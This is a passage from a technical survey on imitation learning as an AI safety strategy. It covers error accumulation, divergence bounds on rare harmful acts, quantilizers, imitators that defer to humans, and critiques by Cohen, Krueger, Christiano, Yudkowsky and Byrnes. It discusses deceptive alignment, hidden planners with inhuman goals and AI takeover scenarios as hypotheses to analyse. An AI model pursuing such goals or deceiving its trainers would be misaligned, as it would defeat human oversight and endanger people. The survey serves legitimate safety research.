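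*THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had four language models make 102 daily trading decisions with real market data. Each model played an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor, and learned each day how its last decision had turned out. The roles changed the models' behavior but did not produce consistent characters. In some runs, the model settled into a narrow habit and largely ignored the market, while in others its behavior changed erratically between attempts.

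*E2SIM* (2026) simulated the daily lives of ten fictional people for several weeks. With most of the existing methods it tested, 35% to 60% of the actions in later weeks were exact repeats. Its own method, which tracks each character's changing circumstances, reduced this to 1% to 3%. But real people also repeat themselves, and neither study had real people's choices to compare with the models' choices.

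Other studies use real people but prevent errors from accumulating:

- *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) predicts what users of the video app Kuaishou did next, given their actual past behavior.
- *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) gives the model the real conversation up to each test point, specifically to exclude accumulated differences.
- *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) treats each round of an experiment as independent, partly so that a mistake in one round can't affect the next.

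*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that when LLMs predict the behavior of characters from novels and biographies, early errors make later predictions worse. But its multiple-choice test always gave the models the character's true earlier behavior, so the scores can't show whether one wrong prediction leads to another. The best models chose the right behavior from four options less than 60% of the time.

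A simulation of a person can be inaccurate before any drift occurs. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a large study of "digital twins", language models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers to new questions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own. In a related analysis, accuracy was 76.5% with demographic information alone and 75.7% with 500 of the person's answers. If a simulation starts this far from the individual, accumulated error may be a smaller problem than the error at the first step.

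### Free-running simulations of real people

Two studies let a model act on its own earlier choices and compare its behavior with that of real people. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed an office for 43 hours and simulated an eight-hour day for five of the people in it. The simulations that used statistics on how real activities follow one another came closest to the real mix and order of activities, but they broke the day into too many short episodes and made each person's days too similar. Some simulations matched the group as a whole but got individuals wrong.

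*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 people to test a model in two modes. In replay mode, the model predicts each action from the shopper's real situation. In rollout mode, it acts alone until the session ends. Comparing the two modes is the right way to measure accumulation, but replay is scored on individual choices, while rollout is scored on quantities such as session length and the mix of decisions. The sessions are also short, averaging about nine actions.

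Their method, which trains the model using a teacher's feedback on the model's own responses, gave the best overall fidelity of the methods they compared. But each response starts from a situation that a real shopper reached, so unlike DAgger, the method doesn't train the model on situations that its earlier actions caused.

### What has not been measured

None of these studies compares how far a model drifts from a particular person over hundreds of its own decisions with its error when it predicts from that person's real history. Such a test would need to use the same measure of fidelity in both cases and include tasks of several lengths. It would also need to compare the person with themselves on another day, because some of the difference between the model and the person would be ordinary human variation.

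The hardest part would be collecting the person's choices in situations that the model created, as DAgger does. To attribute the remaining drift to the model class, researchers would also have to vary the model's size and inputs separately, as in the chess studies. It is unknown how much reinforcement learning changes this drift, because tests of long-running agents score only the outcome.

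## Does closeness to a human rule out acts no human would take?

An imitator can behave like a person in 99% of its runs and do something disastrous in the other 1%. Whether a small distance from the human's policy rules this out depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a human causes a harmful event E in one run in a million, and the imitator's distribution over whole runs is within 0.01 of the human's.

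### What each distance allows

Sort the runs into those that contain E and those that don't. Grouping outcomes never increases total variation, Hellinger distance or KL divergence, so the probabilities of these two groups must also be within 0.01 of each other. If p is the human's probability of E and r is the imitator's, a limit on forward KL requires

p log(p/r) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−r)) ≤ 0.01

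Reverse KL swaps p and r. Solving for the largest possible r gives:

| Distance limited to 0.01 | Human causes E once in a million runs | Human never causes E |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.02% | 1.00% |
| Forward KL | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Reverse KL | 0.16% | 0 |
| Logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio | 0.0001% | 0 |

An imitator that copies the human in 99% of runs and causes E in the rest comes close to the first three limits. In a million runs, it causes E about 10,000 times, compared with once for the human. Yet this raises the log-loss by only 0.01 nats for the whole run, while Chinchilla's approximation error, as estimated from the 2022 scaling law, was 0.083 nats for every token.

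Reverse KL is stricter because it averages over what the imitator does, but its limit on the imitator depends only logarithmically on the human's probability of causing E. If the human caused E once in a billion runs instead of once in a million, the limit would fall only from 0.16% to 0.08%. Reverse KL excludes E completely only if the human's probability is exactly zero, so it can't do so when a softmax network is used in place of the human, because a softmax gives every action a nonzero probability.

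A much smaller distance would also exclude E. At a squared Hellinger distance of one in a million, the imitator causes E in at most about four runs in a million. For a class of a million policies that includes the human's, Foster and colleagues' bound guarantees that distance after about 34 million demonstrations. If the class doesn't include the human's policy, the error floor may keep the distance far above this level for any amount of data.

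### Likelihood-ratio bounds

Suppose no run is more than K times as likely under the imitator as under the human. Adding up the runs that contain E gives

P^π(E) ≤ K · P⋆(E)

With K = 10, an event that the human causes once in a million runs happens at most once in 100,000 runs, and an event that the human never causes never happens. Of the five limits, only this one bounds the probability of E by a fixed multiple of its probability under the human.

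The earlier density-ratio assumption still allows the model to take actions that no human would. W limits the human's probability of an action divided by the model's, which only prevents the model from giving too little probability to actions the human takes.

A bound on the probability ratio at each step also weakens over a long task. If each action is at most k times as likely under the imitator as under the human, a run of H steps is at most k^H times as likely, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel. For k = 1.01, the factor is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. After 1,389 steps it exceeds a million, and the bound no longer rules out an imitator that always causes E.

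The full factor applies only if E depends on a choice at every step. Suppose a human flips a fair coin to choose between two buttons for each of 20 presses, and one particular sequence opens a dangerous valve. The human enters that sequence with probability 1/1,048,576. An imitator that always follows the sequence is never more than twice as likely as the human to make any given press, yet it always opens the valve. If a single press opened the valve, doubling the probability of that press would only double the risk.

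Testing is a slow way to establish such a bound. A tester needs about 3 million runs without E to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the imitator causes E less than once in a million runs.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a design that has a ratio bound by construction, called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarizes the idea. A quantilizer needs a utility function that scores actions and a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It chooses as follows:

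1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the best ones, until together they make up a share q of the base distribution.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, for any cost that is never negative. Suppose the utility function wrongly ranks a harmful plan first, and a human would choose that plan once in a million times. A maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer chooses it once in 100,000 times with q = 0.1 and once in 10,000 times with q = 0.01.

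Quantilizers are also the best design under this limit on harm. The limit must hold however harm is distributed across actions, even if a single action carries all of it, so no action may become more than 1/q times as likely. Expected utility is highest under that cap when the best-ranked actions get as much probability as the cap allows.

A penalty on reverse KL has no such cap. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* treats KL and the largest likelihood ratio as members of one family of divergences, and shows that only the ratio produces a quantilizer. An agent that maximizes its score minus c times its reverse KL from the base distribution multiplies each action's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/c). A plan that people choose once in a million times becomes as likely as all the others combined if it scores about 13.8c higher than they do.

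The cost guarantee assumes that the utility function leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also considers unstated benefits. Let k be the most that the human's actions lose on average on the unstated part of the goal, and c the most that any action can gain on it. The quantilizer's loss on this part is then at most

k/q + c(1−q)/q

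With k = 0, c = 10 and q = 0.1, this is 90. Hidden gains may balance the human's hidden losses, and the quantilizer can multiply the losses while dropping the gains. If the hidden gains and losses have no limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

Carey built quantilizers by cloning only the best-scoring human demonstrations and tested them on three control and video-game tasks with misleading scores. They beat reinforcement learning on the true objective in all three. Compared with plain cloning, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. A clone of the best demonstrations is only an approximate quantilizer. Cloning controls forward KL, which doesn't guarantee the ratio bound.

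### When the base distribution is a flawed model of people

People can't state the probabilities of their own actions, so the quantilizer has to use a model's probability of E, and it multiplies that probability, including any error, by up to 1/q. The human would cause E once in a million times, but a model within 0.01 of the human in total variation may give E a probability of 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can cause E 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 can cause it every time. The ratio bound still holds, but it limits E's probability only relative to the model's distribution.

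The model can also fail to reproduce what people do well. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human does. A model of human play trained within the AI's limits rarely completes a puzzle, so a quantilizer based on that model rarely does either. A weaker divergence would let the AI solve the puzzle, but would give little assurance that it did so as a person would.

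*Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses using a language model as the base. Such a model is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Asking it to write as an exceptionally capable person makes both good answers and bad outcomes more likely. As with a quantilizer, conditioning on a description that fits 1% of writers can make any event up to 100 times as likely.

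The compounding factor returns in long tasks. A quantilizer that chooses a complete plan once has a factor of 1/q, but one that chooses separately at each of H steps can have a factor of (1/q)^H. With q = 0.1, six choices can make a one-in-a-million outcome certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step tasks and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, under the assumption that costs at different steps are independent. The dangerous valve violates this kind of assumption because each press is harmless by itself.

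### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, obtain a ratio bound by deferring to the human. Their imitator acts in an environment that never restarts, so it can't practice first, and both the environment and the human may depend on the entire history. It begins with a list of candidate models of the human, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the human choose an action. At each step it does the following:

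1. It takes seriously every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the human to choose the action.

Suppose one top model gives braking a probability of 0.9 and continuing 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, continues with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If any top model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it without asking.

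If the human's true policy is among the top models, the minimum can't exceed the human's own probability. The human may also choose the action when asked, which adds θ times that probability. The total is therefore at most

(1+θ) · π⋆(a|s)

Multiplying this per-step ratio bound over the steps gives a bound for the whole run. If the values of θ along a run add up to 5, the imitator is at most e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the human to produce that run. To keep the factor small, the imitator has to ask less and less often.

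Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. If w is the prior weight of the human's true policy and |A| the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The cube arises because the imitator learns about the human only when it asks. The sum of θ can still be infinite, so the questions may never stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the imitator would ask about 200 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in its first million.

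In a toy test, an imitator whose 531,441 candidate models included the true policy recommended restaurants to three demanding clients. It asked for help about 487 times on average, in roughly 4% of the cases that needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

### The theorem on rare events

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem bounds the probability of any event under the imitator by a function of its probability under the human. For any fixed number of steps, the bound goes to zero as the probability under the human goes to zero. Unlike bounds that assume a maximum loss, the theorem holds however harmful the event is. It assumes that the environment and the human respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

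The bound falls very slowly, only like a power of the logarithm of the human's probability. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which no practical task would reach. For a 100-step task, the formula in the proof gives an upper limit below 1 only if the human's probability is less than about 10^(−1,600,000). A cruder argument gives a tighter limit here. Since 1+θ is at most 2, the ratio over 100 steps is at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Neither calculation gives a useful limit for an event that has a one-in-a-million probability under the human policy.

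The theorem also covers only runs in which the true policy always stays among the top models. That condition fails with probability at most α/w, which is 1% in the example. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires an α 10,000 times smaller, which makes the bound on θ³ a trillion times larger. Cohen and colleagues call the worst-case dependence on w a weakness, and suggest that watching the human for a while before the imitator starts acting could often raise w. Their result is best read as a proof that this kind of protection is possible in principle.

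### What the proof needs from the model class

Cohen and colleagues assume that the human's policy is on the list of models, though they concede that some mismatch with a real person is inevitable. Their proof uses this assumption twice. The minimum across the top models is a safe underestimate because one of those models is correct, and the questions become rarer because the top models all converge to the correct one.

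Safety with respect to E requires less than this. It is enough that, at each step, some top model does not overestimate the probability of the actions that lead to E, even if that model is wrong about everything else. But the weights depend on overall fit, so the imitator may discard such a model. If it fits the human's choices worse than its rivals by 0.01 nats per observed action, its relative weight falls below 0.0001 after about 920 observations. Lowering α keeps more models but makes the imitator ask more often. If several wrong models stay on the list and their predictions continue to differ, it may never stop asking.

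Cohen and colleagues conjecture that if the model in the class that is closest to the human rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. They leave the misspecified case to later work.

Taking the minimum can also protect a system that optimizes a reward while staying close to an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a KL limit relative to an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages its models, can be much weaker than the same limit relative to the human. If a model with weight 1/1,000 gives E probability 1, the average gives E a probability of at least 0.1%. An optimizer that always causes E but otherwise follows the imitator's distribution then has a reverse KL of at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the base is instead the pessimistic imitator with a small enough α, the KL limit is at least as strong as one relative to the human. However,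 there may be no policy with a small KL from that base, and the system then still needs human oversight.

### Stopping when the environment changes

A learner trained on dry roads may have no basis for choosing among its models on ice. *Learning When to Stop*, from May 2026, studies a learner that can stop before it acts on a bad guess. The learner receives ordinary demonstrations from the training environment, but only the states the expert visited in the new environment. For example, it might have complete records from a fleet of instrumented cars in one city, but only dashcam footage, without the steering commands, from another.

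When the class contains a deterministic expert, the SeqRejectron algorithm finds all the policies that match every training demonstration. It runs one of them and uses a few others as validators. It stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

At least one validator has to disagree with the running policy before the expert would, even though the expert's actions in the new environment are unknown. A small random set of validators is enough. Suppose we draw 19 validators and one more policy from the same distribution. By symmetry, the extra policy is the first of the 20 to disagree with the running policy at most 5% of the time. The algorithm chooses this distribution so that a similar guarantee holds whichever of the matching policies is the expert's.

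With a million policies and a million runs of each kind, the theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the learner stops in at most 1.6% of training runs. In the new environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's over the same steps by at most 6.8% of the largest possible cost. Neither number depends on the horizon if the policy class and the maximum cost stay fixed. But the second guarantee adds an allowance to the expert's cost, as a total variation bound does, so it still allows an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the expert to be much more likely under the learner.

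If the expert is outside the class, no policy may match all the demonstrations. The algorithm then penalizes validators for disagreeing with the training data instead of excluding them. Let Δ be the paper's measure of misspecification, the best policy's chance of departing from the expert during a run in the worse of the two environments. With unlimited data, K validators and a penalty weight of Λ, the guarantees are

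stopping rate in training ≤ (K+1)Δ + 1/Λ

extra cost in the new environment ≤ Δ + ΛΔ + 1/K

where the second is a fraction of the largest possible cost. More validators catch more departures, but each can also be wrong and stop the learner unnecessarily. Setting both K and Λ to about 1/√Δ balances these effects, and both bounds are then roughly 2√Δ:

| Misspecification, Δ | Validators, K | Bound on stopping rate and on extra cost |
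|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 44% |

The best policy in the class would lose at most a fraction Δ of the largest cost without ever stopping, but the learner can't identify that policy from the training environment. The guarantee is weaker for long tasks because Δ covers the whole run. A policy with an independent 0.01% chance of departing from the expert at each step has Δ = 0.095 over 1,000 steps, and the bounds rise to about 70%.

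The experiment used a simulated lunar lander, with wind added in the new environment. A heuristic version with three validators handed control to the expert in almost no training runs but much more often in the wind. With a suitable threshold, its cost was lower than that of plain cloning. The expert was a neural-network controller, so the experiment doesn't test whether the validators would detect where a model of a person is wrong.

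### Errors that every model shares

Asking and stopping both depend on disagreement between models. Suppose ten models each choose a harmful action in 1% of situations. If their mistakes are independent, all ten agree on the harmful action in about one situation in 10²⁰. If they all make the same mistake in the same situations, they agree on it in 1% of situations, and adding more models of the same kind doesn't help.

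Missing inputs cause this kind of agreement. In the earlier example of the driver who brakes at a honk, every well-trained model that receives only the camera image gives braking a probability of one half. The minimum over the models is also one half for each action, so Cohen and colleagues' imitator never queries the human. After a honk, it fails to brake half the time, although the human always brakes. The likelihood ratio between the imitator's behavior and the human's *given the image* is still exactly 1. Even a perfect ratio bound measured on the model's inputs therefore allows an act that no human would take after a honk.

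Asking the human for help corrects errors that the models don't share, even if none of them can represent the right action, because the human takes that step. Stopping when the models disagree can give the human control before a mistake, if the disagreement appears in time and the human can recover from the current state. When the models share an error, the signal to ask must come from another source, such as a microphone or a person who watches the road without waiting to be asked.

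## Do safety arguments for human-imitating AI survive a permanent imitation error?

The idea that an AI could be safe because it imitates people rests on a short argument:

1. People very rarely cause catastrophes on purpose.
2. The system acts almost as a person would in the same situation.
3. Therefore, the system very rarely causes catastrophes either.

The safety conclusion would follow if the system acted exactly as a person would, but if it only comes close, the conclusion depends on what the remaining errors are like. A policy within 0.01 of the human's in total variation can still cause a disaster in 1% of its runs. If the human's policy lies outside the model class, more data may never bring the learner closer.

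### What the proponents claim

Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other files, and recording what they type. A learner then selects the most probable policy from a set "which includes the truth" (the realizability assumption) and freezes it. Cohen asks whether many fast copies of this policy could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. He grants that a real system would need approximations, but does not specify how accurate they must be.

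In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a safety argument that allows for imperfect imitation. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome must carefully justify every step leading to it.

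This is a reasonable place to put the burden of proof, but a policy can imitate well on average and still do something disastrous in rare runs. Cohen and Hutter therefore also need reasons to think that training won't leave such an error, and they spend most of their paper arguing against mechanisms that might produce it.

The AI safety company Conjecture wants a system's reasoning, as well as its output, to resemble a person's. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) calls for systems that are good at chess, and safe, for the same reasons that humans are. Their builders would use understandable components, rely on opaque neural networks as little as possible, and keep track of where they used them. When such a system failed, it would fail as people do. Conjecture claims that society has long experience with human failures, not that people are inherently safe. The proposal has few technical details,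 and several readers objected that it lists desirable properties without explaining how to achieve them.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) treats imitation as a gradual form of mind uploading. A program that learns a person's behavior in increasing detail would eventually act like an emulation of that person, and Wyeth expects a typical emulation to care at least a little about its original. But Wyeth suspects that imitation with massive neural networks isn't safe by default, and claims only that some safe imitation algorithm should exist.

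### Could an imitator learn to plan without human limits?

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a flexible model trained on human decisions should learn something close to the process behind them, which involves planning. Because it probably won't learn that process exactly, it may become a capable planner with the wrong goals. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the model might infer planning with no time limit.

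Cohen replied that the data would quickly rule out such a planner. The recorded people never try to take over the world, so a model that treats them as ruthless planners makes false predictions. Krueger called this a very good argument, but suggested that a neural network that learns in bursts of insight might discover planning first and the human restrictions on planning later, leaving a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter answer that an AI able to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. If a small change would make the model fit the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

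Their answer assumes that the model class contains the better-fitting policy. Suppose instead that it contains only a far-sighted planner, which agrees with the person on 99.9% of recorded choices, and a cautious rule of thumb, which agrees on 99%. Each assigns 99% probability to its preferred action. The planner's average log-loss is 0.015 and the cautious rule's is 0.056, so with enough data cloning returns the planner. It does so even if the planner's few disagreements are the occasions when the person passed up a chance to gain power, and the cautious rule's are all typing errors.

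If the class also contained a policy that agreed with the person every time, 2,000 recorded choices would favor it over the planner by about 10,000 to 1. Cohen's reply therefore works under realizability, but under misspecification, evidence against a dangerous planner counts only in proportion to how often that evidence appears, and the planner can still fit the data best overall.

It is unclear whether real model classes have this problem. A network large enough to plan better than people may well be able to represent their limits too. Krueger also suggests that the concern might not matter in practice, because mistakes in the copy may be fairly harmless or because designers could exclude policies that plan from the model class.

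### What if the imitator can't do what the human does?

Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* says the main advantage of an imitator is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", then gives an example in which this is the wrong thing to want. A person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. By many definitions of the best imitation, the robot should knock the pile over every time.

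The measures used for imitation learning mostly agree with Christiano:

| | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Successful stacks | 0% | 95% |
| Total variation from the human | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.55 | 1.90 |
| Reverse KL | 3.0 | infinite |

Total variation doesn't distinguish the two robots. Forward KL is infinite for both, because neither ever stacks quickly. If every policy instead gives fast stacking the same tiny probability, the robot that always fails has the lower log-loss by about 0.15 nats, so cloning would choose it too.

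Cohen responded that an imitator will still learn every human skill it is able to learn, and that wanting it to just solve the task amounts to wishing for a safe general AI. This is a fair defense of safety, since a robot that drops blocks is useless but not dangerous. But failure is more harmful in other tasks. For example, a robot that can copy a surgeon's first incision but not the stitches should not begin the operation.

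Better demonstrations can remove some of these mismatches. Christiano suggests defining "what the human would do" as what they would do if they were operating the AI by remote control. A person controlling the slow robot arm would also stack slowly, so the robot could copy them. For tasks that people do badly even by remote control, he suggests imitating a person helped by another AI. The safety argument must then cover that AI too.

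### Does predicting people require inhuman abilities?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can publish a hash followed by the original text, but predicting the text from the hash requires breaking the code. People also make mistakes without foreseeing them, while predicting their writing well requires anticipating those mistakes. An actress who reproduces someone's errors perfectly isn't necessarily as error-prone as they are. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a model trained to predict text ended up thinking as humans do.

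Yudkowsky's argument doesn't undermine the safety of a perfect imitator. If a model's probabilities equal the human's in every situation, sampling from them produces human behavior regardless of the computation behind it. The computation matters once there is an error, because how a model fails depends on how it works. The argument is a problem for anyone who expects a model trained only on human output to fail as people do. Conjecture tries to avoid this problem by designing the reasoning itself.

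Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that it describes the training task, not what any particular model learns. Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading that success at predicting text doesn't stop improving at the human level. But a model can have unusual abilities without using them for goals of its own.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, that these decisions must serve a goal, and that most goals are best served by first taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subroutine making such decisions needs to model only the computation it is part of, which ends when the prediction is complete. It has never observed its choices affecting the outside world, so a model in which they do would be needlessly complex. An imitator may also contain a planner that works out what a human planner would do, but the resulting plan is only a step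 in the calculation, and nothing carries it out.

They also consider deceptive alignment, in which an agent inside the network imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. During training, the agent could do no better than pass on the output of whatever part of the network computes the human's action. A component without goals could do the same, so they expect training to gradually remove the agent. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture. A permanent error weakens it further. If the part that computes the human's action makes mistakes, an agent that corrects some of them improves the fit, so training would favor keeping it.

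Missing inputs also make prediction harder, since the model has to guess what the person already knew. Wyeth calls this the biggest obstacle to getting the uploading proposal right, because the model has to predict both the person and the world unless its inputs cover everything outside the person that affects their behavior. Wyeth also suggests giving the model recordings of the person's brain activity, so that prediction is barely harder than simulating the person. The recordings would become increasingly out of date during training, to stop the model from reading decisions the person had already made from them.

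### Can an imitator keep learning and remain an imitator?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) accepts that pure imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't, but argues that an AI can go far beyond its human data only by choosing actions for their consequences. If millions of language models were sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and expected to develop new sciences, something would have to determine which new ideas they kept. Errors would compound if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept what worked, selection for results would gradually replace imitation as the source of their behavior.

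One reader objected that people did invent writing and science, so a model that couldn't would be a poor imitation. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of study, but can't imitate the change itself in a way that carries over to new subjects. On this view, the human's way of learning lies outside the model class. Wyeth's proposal would also need a good theory of how an emulation keeps learning over a long time.

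Byrnes attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation. Other readers disputed this because developers now use more reinforcement learning. If they are right, the safety argument already applies to only part of these models' training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents penalized for departing from a purely predictive base model.

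### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if it depends on chance, such as an unlucky draw from the model's probabilities, and systematic if the same situation produces it repeatedly. Approximation error is systematic because the closest policy in the class always differs from the human's in the same situations.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an imitator face the same decision, and the error rate is one in 10,000. If their errors are random and independent, about one copy makes a mistake, and the chance that more than ten do is about one in 100 million. If the error is systematic and deterministic, every copy makes the same mistake on one decision in 10,000. The average number of mistakes is the same, but an institution that can recover from one bad decision may not recover from 10,000 simultaneous ones. Systematic errors are therefore especially important for Cohen's plan to run many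 copies of one frozen policy.

A permanent error can also look random. The driver model without a microphone brakes after only half of all honks, as if by chance. Results differ between cars, but every failure happens after a honk, when braking matters most.

Errors do the most damage when they occur in high-stakes situations. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is high-stakes, and an imitator makes mistakes in 0.1% of all situations. In a million situations, it makes about 1,000 mistakes. If they are spread evenly, about one is in a high-stakes situation, but with the same overall accuracy, all 1,000 could be.

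Imitation error may be somewhat concentrated in emergencies. Emergencies are rare, so they contribute little to the average loss, and a model with limited capacity gains more by fitting common situations. Human behavior in emergencies is also more likely to depend on something the model has never received as input. Log-loss can partly counteract this because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but only when the demonstrations include the emergency. Readers of *Just Imitate Humans?* also raised the concern that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances, in which case even a perfect copy wouldn't be.

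### When a permanent error is harmless

Much of an imitator's error may concern style. Suppose a person chooses equally often between two synonyms at 100 places in a document, while the model prefers one of them 90% of the time. This adds about 51 nats of forward KL without changing the meaning. An imitator that copies a person perfectly except that it causes a disaster in one run in 10,000 has a forward KL of only 0.0001 nats. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether an imitator is safe.

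Random errors are also very unlikely to produce an elaborate plot. If a takeover required 20 particular actions and an imitator had an independent 1% chance of taking each by mistake, it would complete all 20 with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Deliberate catastrophes therefore require a systematic error that resembles a goal. This supports Cohen and Hutter's argument, which concerns human extinction through a loss of control. The improbability of long plots offers little protection against accidents, because deleting the only backup or giving the wrong dose takes a single action.

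Cohen argues that a copy with slightly wrong values needn't be dangerous. Complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error in a model of a person. A copy that understood exactly how its values differed from a real person's would have to contain an accurate model of that person, and that model alone would be simpler than the copy and fit the data better. And if the operators assign tasks that people can do and keep everyone reasonably happy, a copy would have to be very different from a person to organize a rebellion. The simplicity argument again depends on the accurate model being in the class. The indifference argument doesn't, but it assumes that the learner's errors are moderate in the respects that matter to us, not only in log-loss.

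Short tasks with human review limit how far errors can grow, because a reviewer may catch a problem in time to correct it. But imitators are useful in Cohen's plan because they are fast and numerous, which also makes their work hard to review. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed do 10,000 person-days of work per day. If checking the work takes 5% as long as doing it, this requires 500 full-time reviewers.

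Larger models can lower the error floor, but they still lack any inputs that the human had and the model doesn't receive. They may also be more capable when they fail. Krueger's dangerous period would come after a model becomes good at planning but before it accurately reproduces human restraint, so safety might not improve steadily with size.

### Do better algorithms keep what made imitation attractive?

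Several methods reduce the damage from misspecification by changing the learner's objective. Each may weaken the assurance that the system does only what a person would do.

Minimizing reverse KL preserves that assurance best, because reverse KL is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to an action the human never takes. But it can make the imitator less useful, as the robot that always drops the blocks shows. The assurance also requires measuring KL against the human's true probabilities, since a KL limit relative to a learned model of the human can be much weaker. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* reports experiments with a fine-tuned language model that suggest this matters in practice, although 2024 systems were not capable enough to show the full predicted failure.

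Learning a reward gives up the assurance. If the reward counts finished stacks and ignores speed, the robot succeeds by stacking more slowly than the person ever does. We wanted that result, but the same freedom to depart from human behavior lets a more capable system pursue the reward in ways its designers would hate. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a reason to drug people by force. Christiano still considers maximization a sensible response to the failure of direct imitation, and the only one that researchers really understood at the time, though he hopes to avoid some of its problems.

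Local search falls in between. A system that considers only small changes to a cloned plan will usually stay close to human behavior, but it still selects changes by their predicted results. Having a learner start practice from states that humans reached doesn't ensure that it behaves like a human afterward.

Asking the human what to do in states the learner reaches keeps human actions as the target, so it preserves more of the original idea than a learned reward does. It can also reveal systematic errors in states that ordinary demonstrations never reach. But a model that can't represent the human's answers will still get some of them wrong.

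### What each version of the argument needs

The claim that an imitator never does anything a person wouldn't do requires exact realizability, or a likelihood-ratio bound that holds in every situation. Cohen's 2019 proposal explicitly assumes realizability, which leaves only estimation error. Without realizability, the claim has no general support, and Christiano's robot example suggests we wouldn't always want it to be true.

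A small error floor is acceptable when the possible harm is limited. If an imitator's runs are within 0.01 of a person's in total variation, and the worst outcome costs $1,000, then using the imitator adds at most $10 to the average cost of a run. This covers many short, reviewed tasks. Catastrophes are harder to cover, because the floor has to be small even after it is multiplied by the number of runs. At a distance of one in a million, 10 million runs a year could still include ten extra catastrophes.

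The arguments of Cohen and Hutter, Conjecture and Wyeth work only if the imitator's errors are limited to certain kinds. They hold if a large permanent error consists of odd word choices and clumsy mistakes, but not if even a small one includes the competent pursuit of an inhuman goal. Matching human behavior closely on average can't establish this limit, so developers have to show that it holds by understanding how the system works or by testing it where the stakes are high. Cohen and Hutter give substantial reasons to doubt that pure imitation would produce a deliberate takeover. Their reasons don't rule out serious accidents, and they don't apply to an imitator that developers later train to plan for long-term results, which Cohen and Hutter consider far more dangerous.
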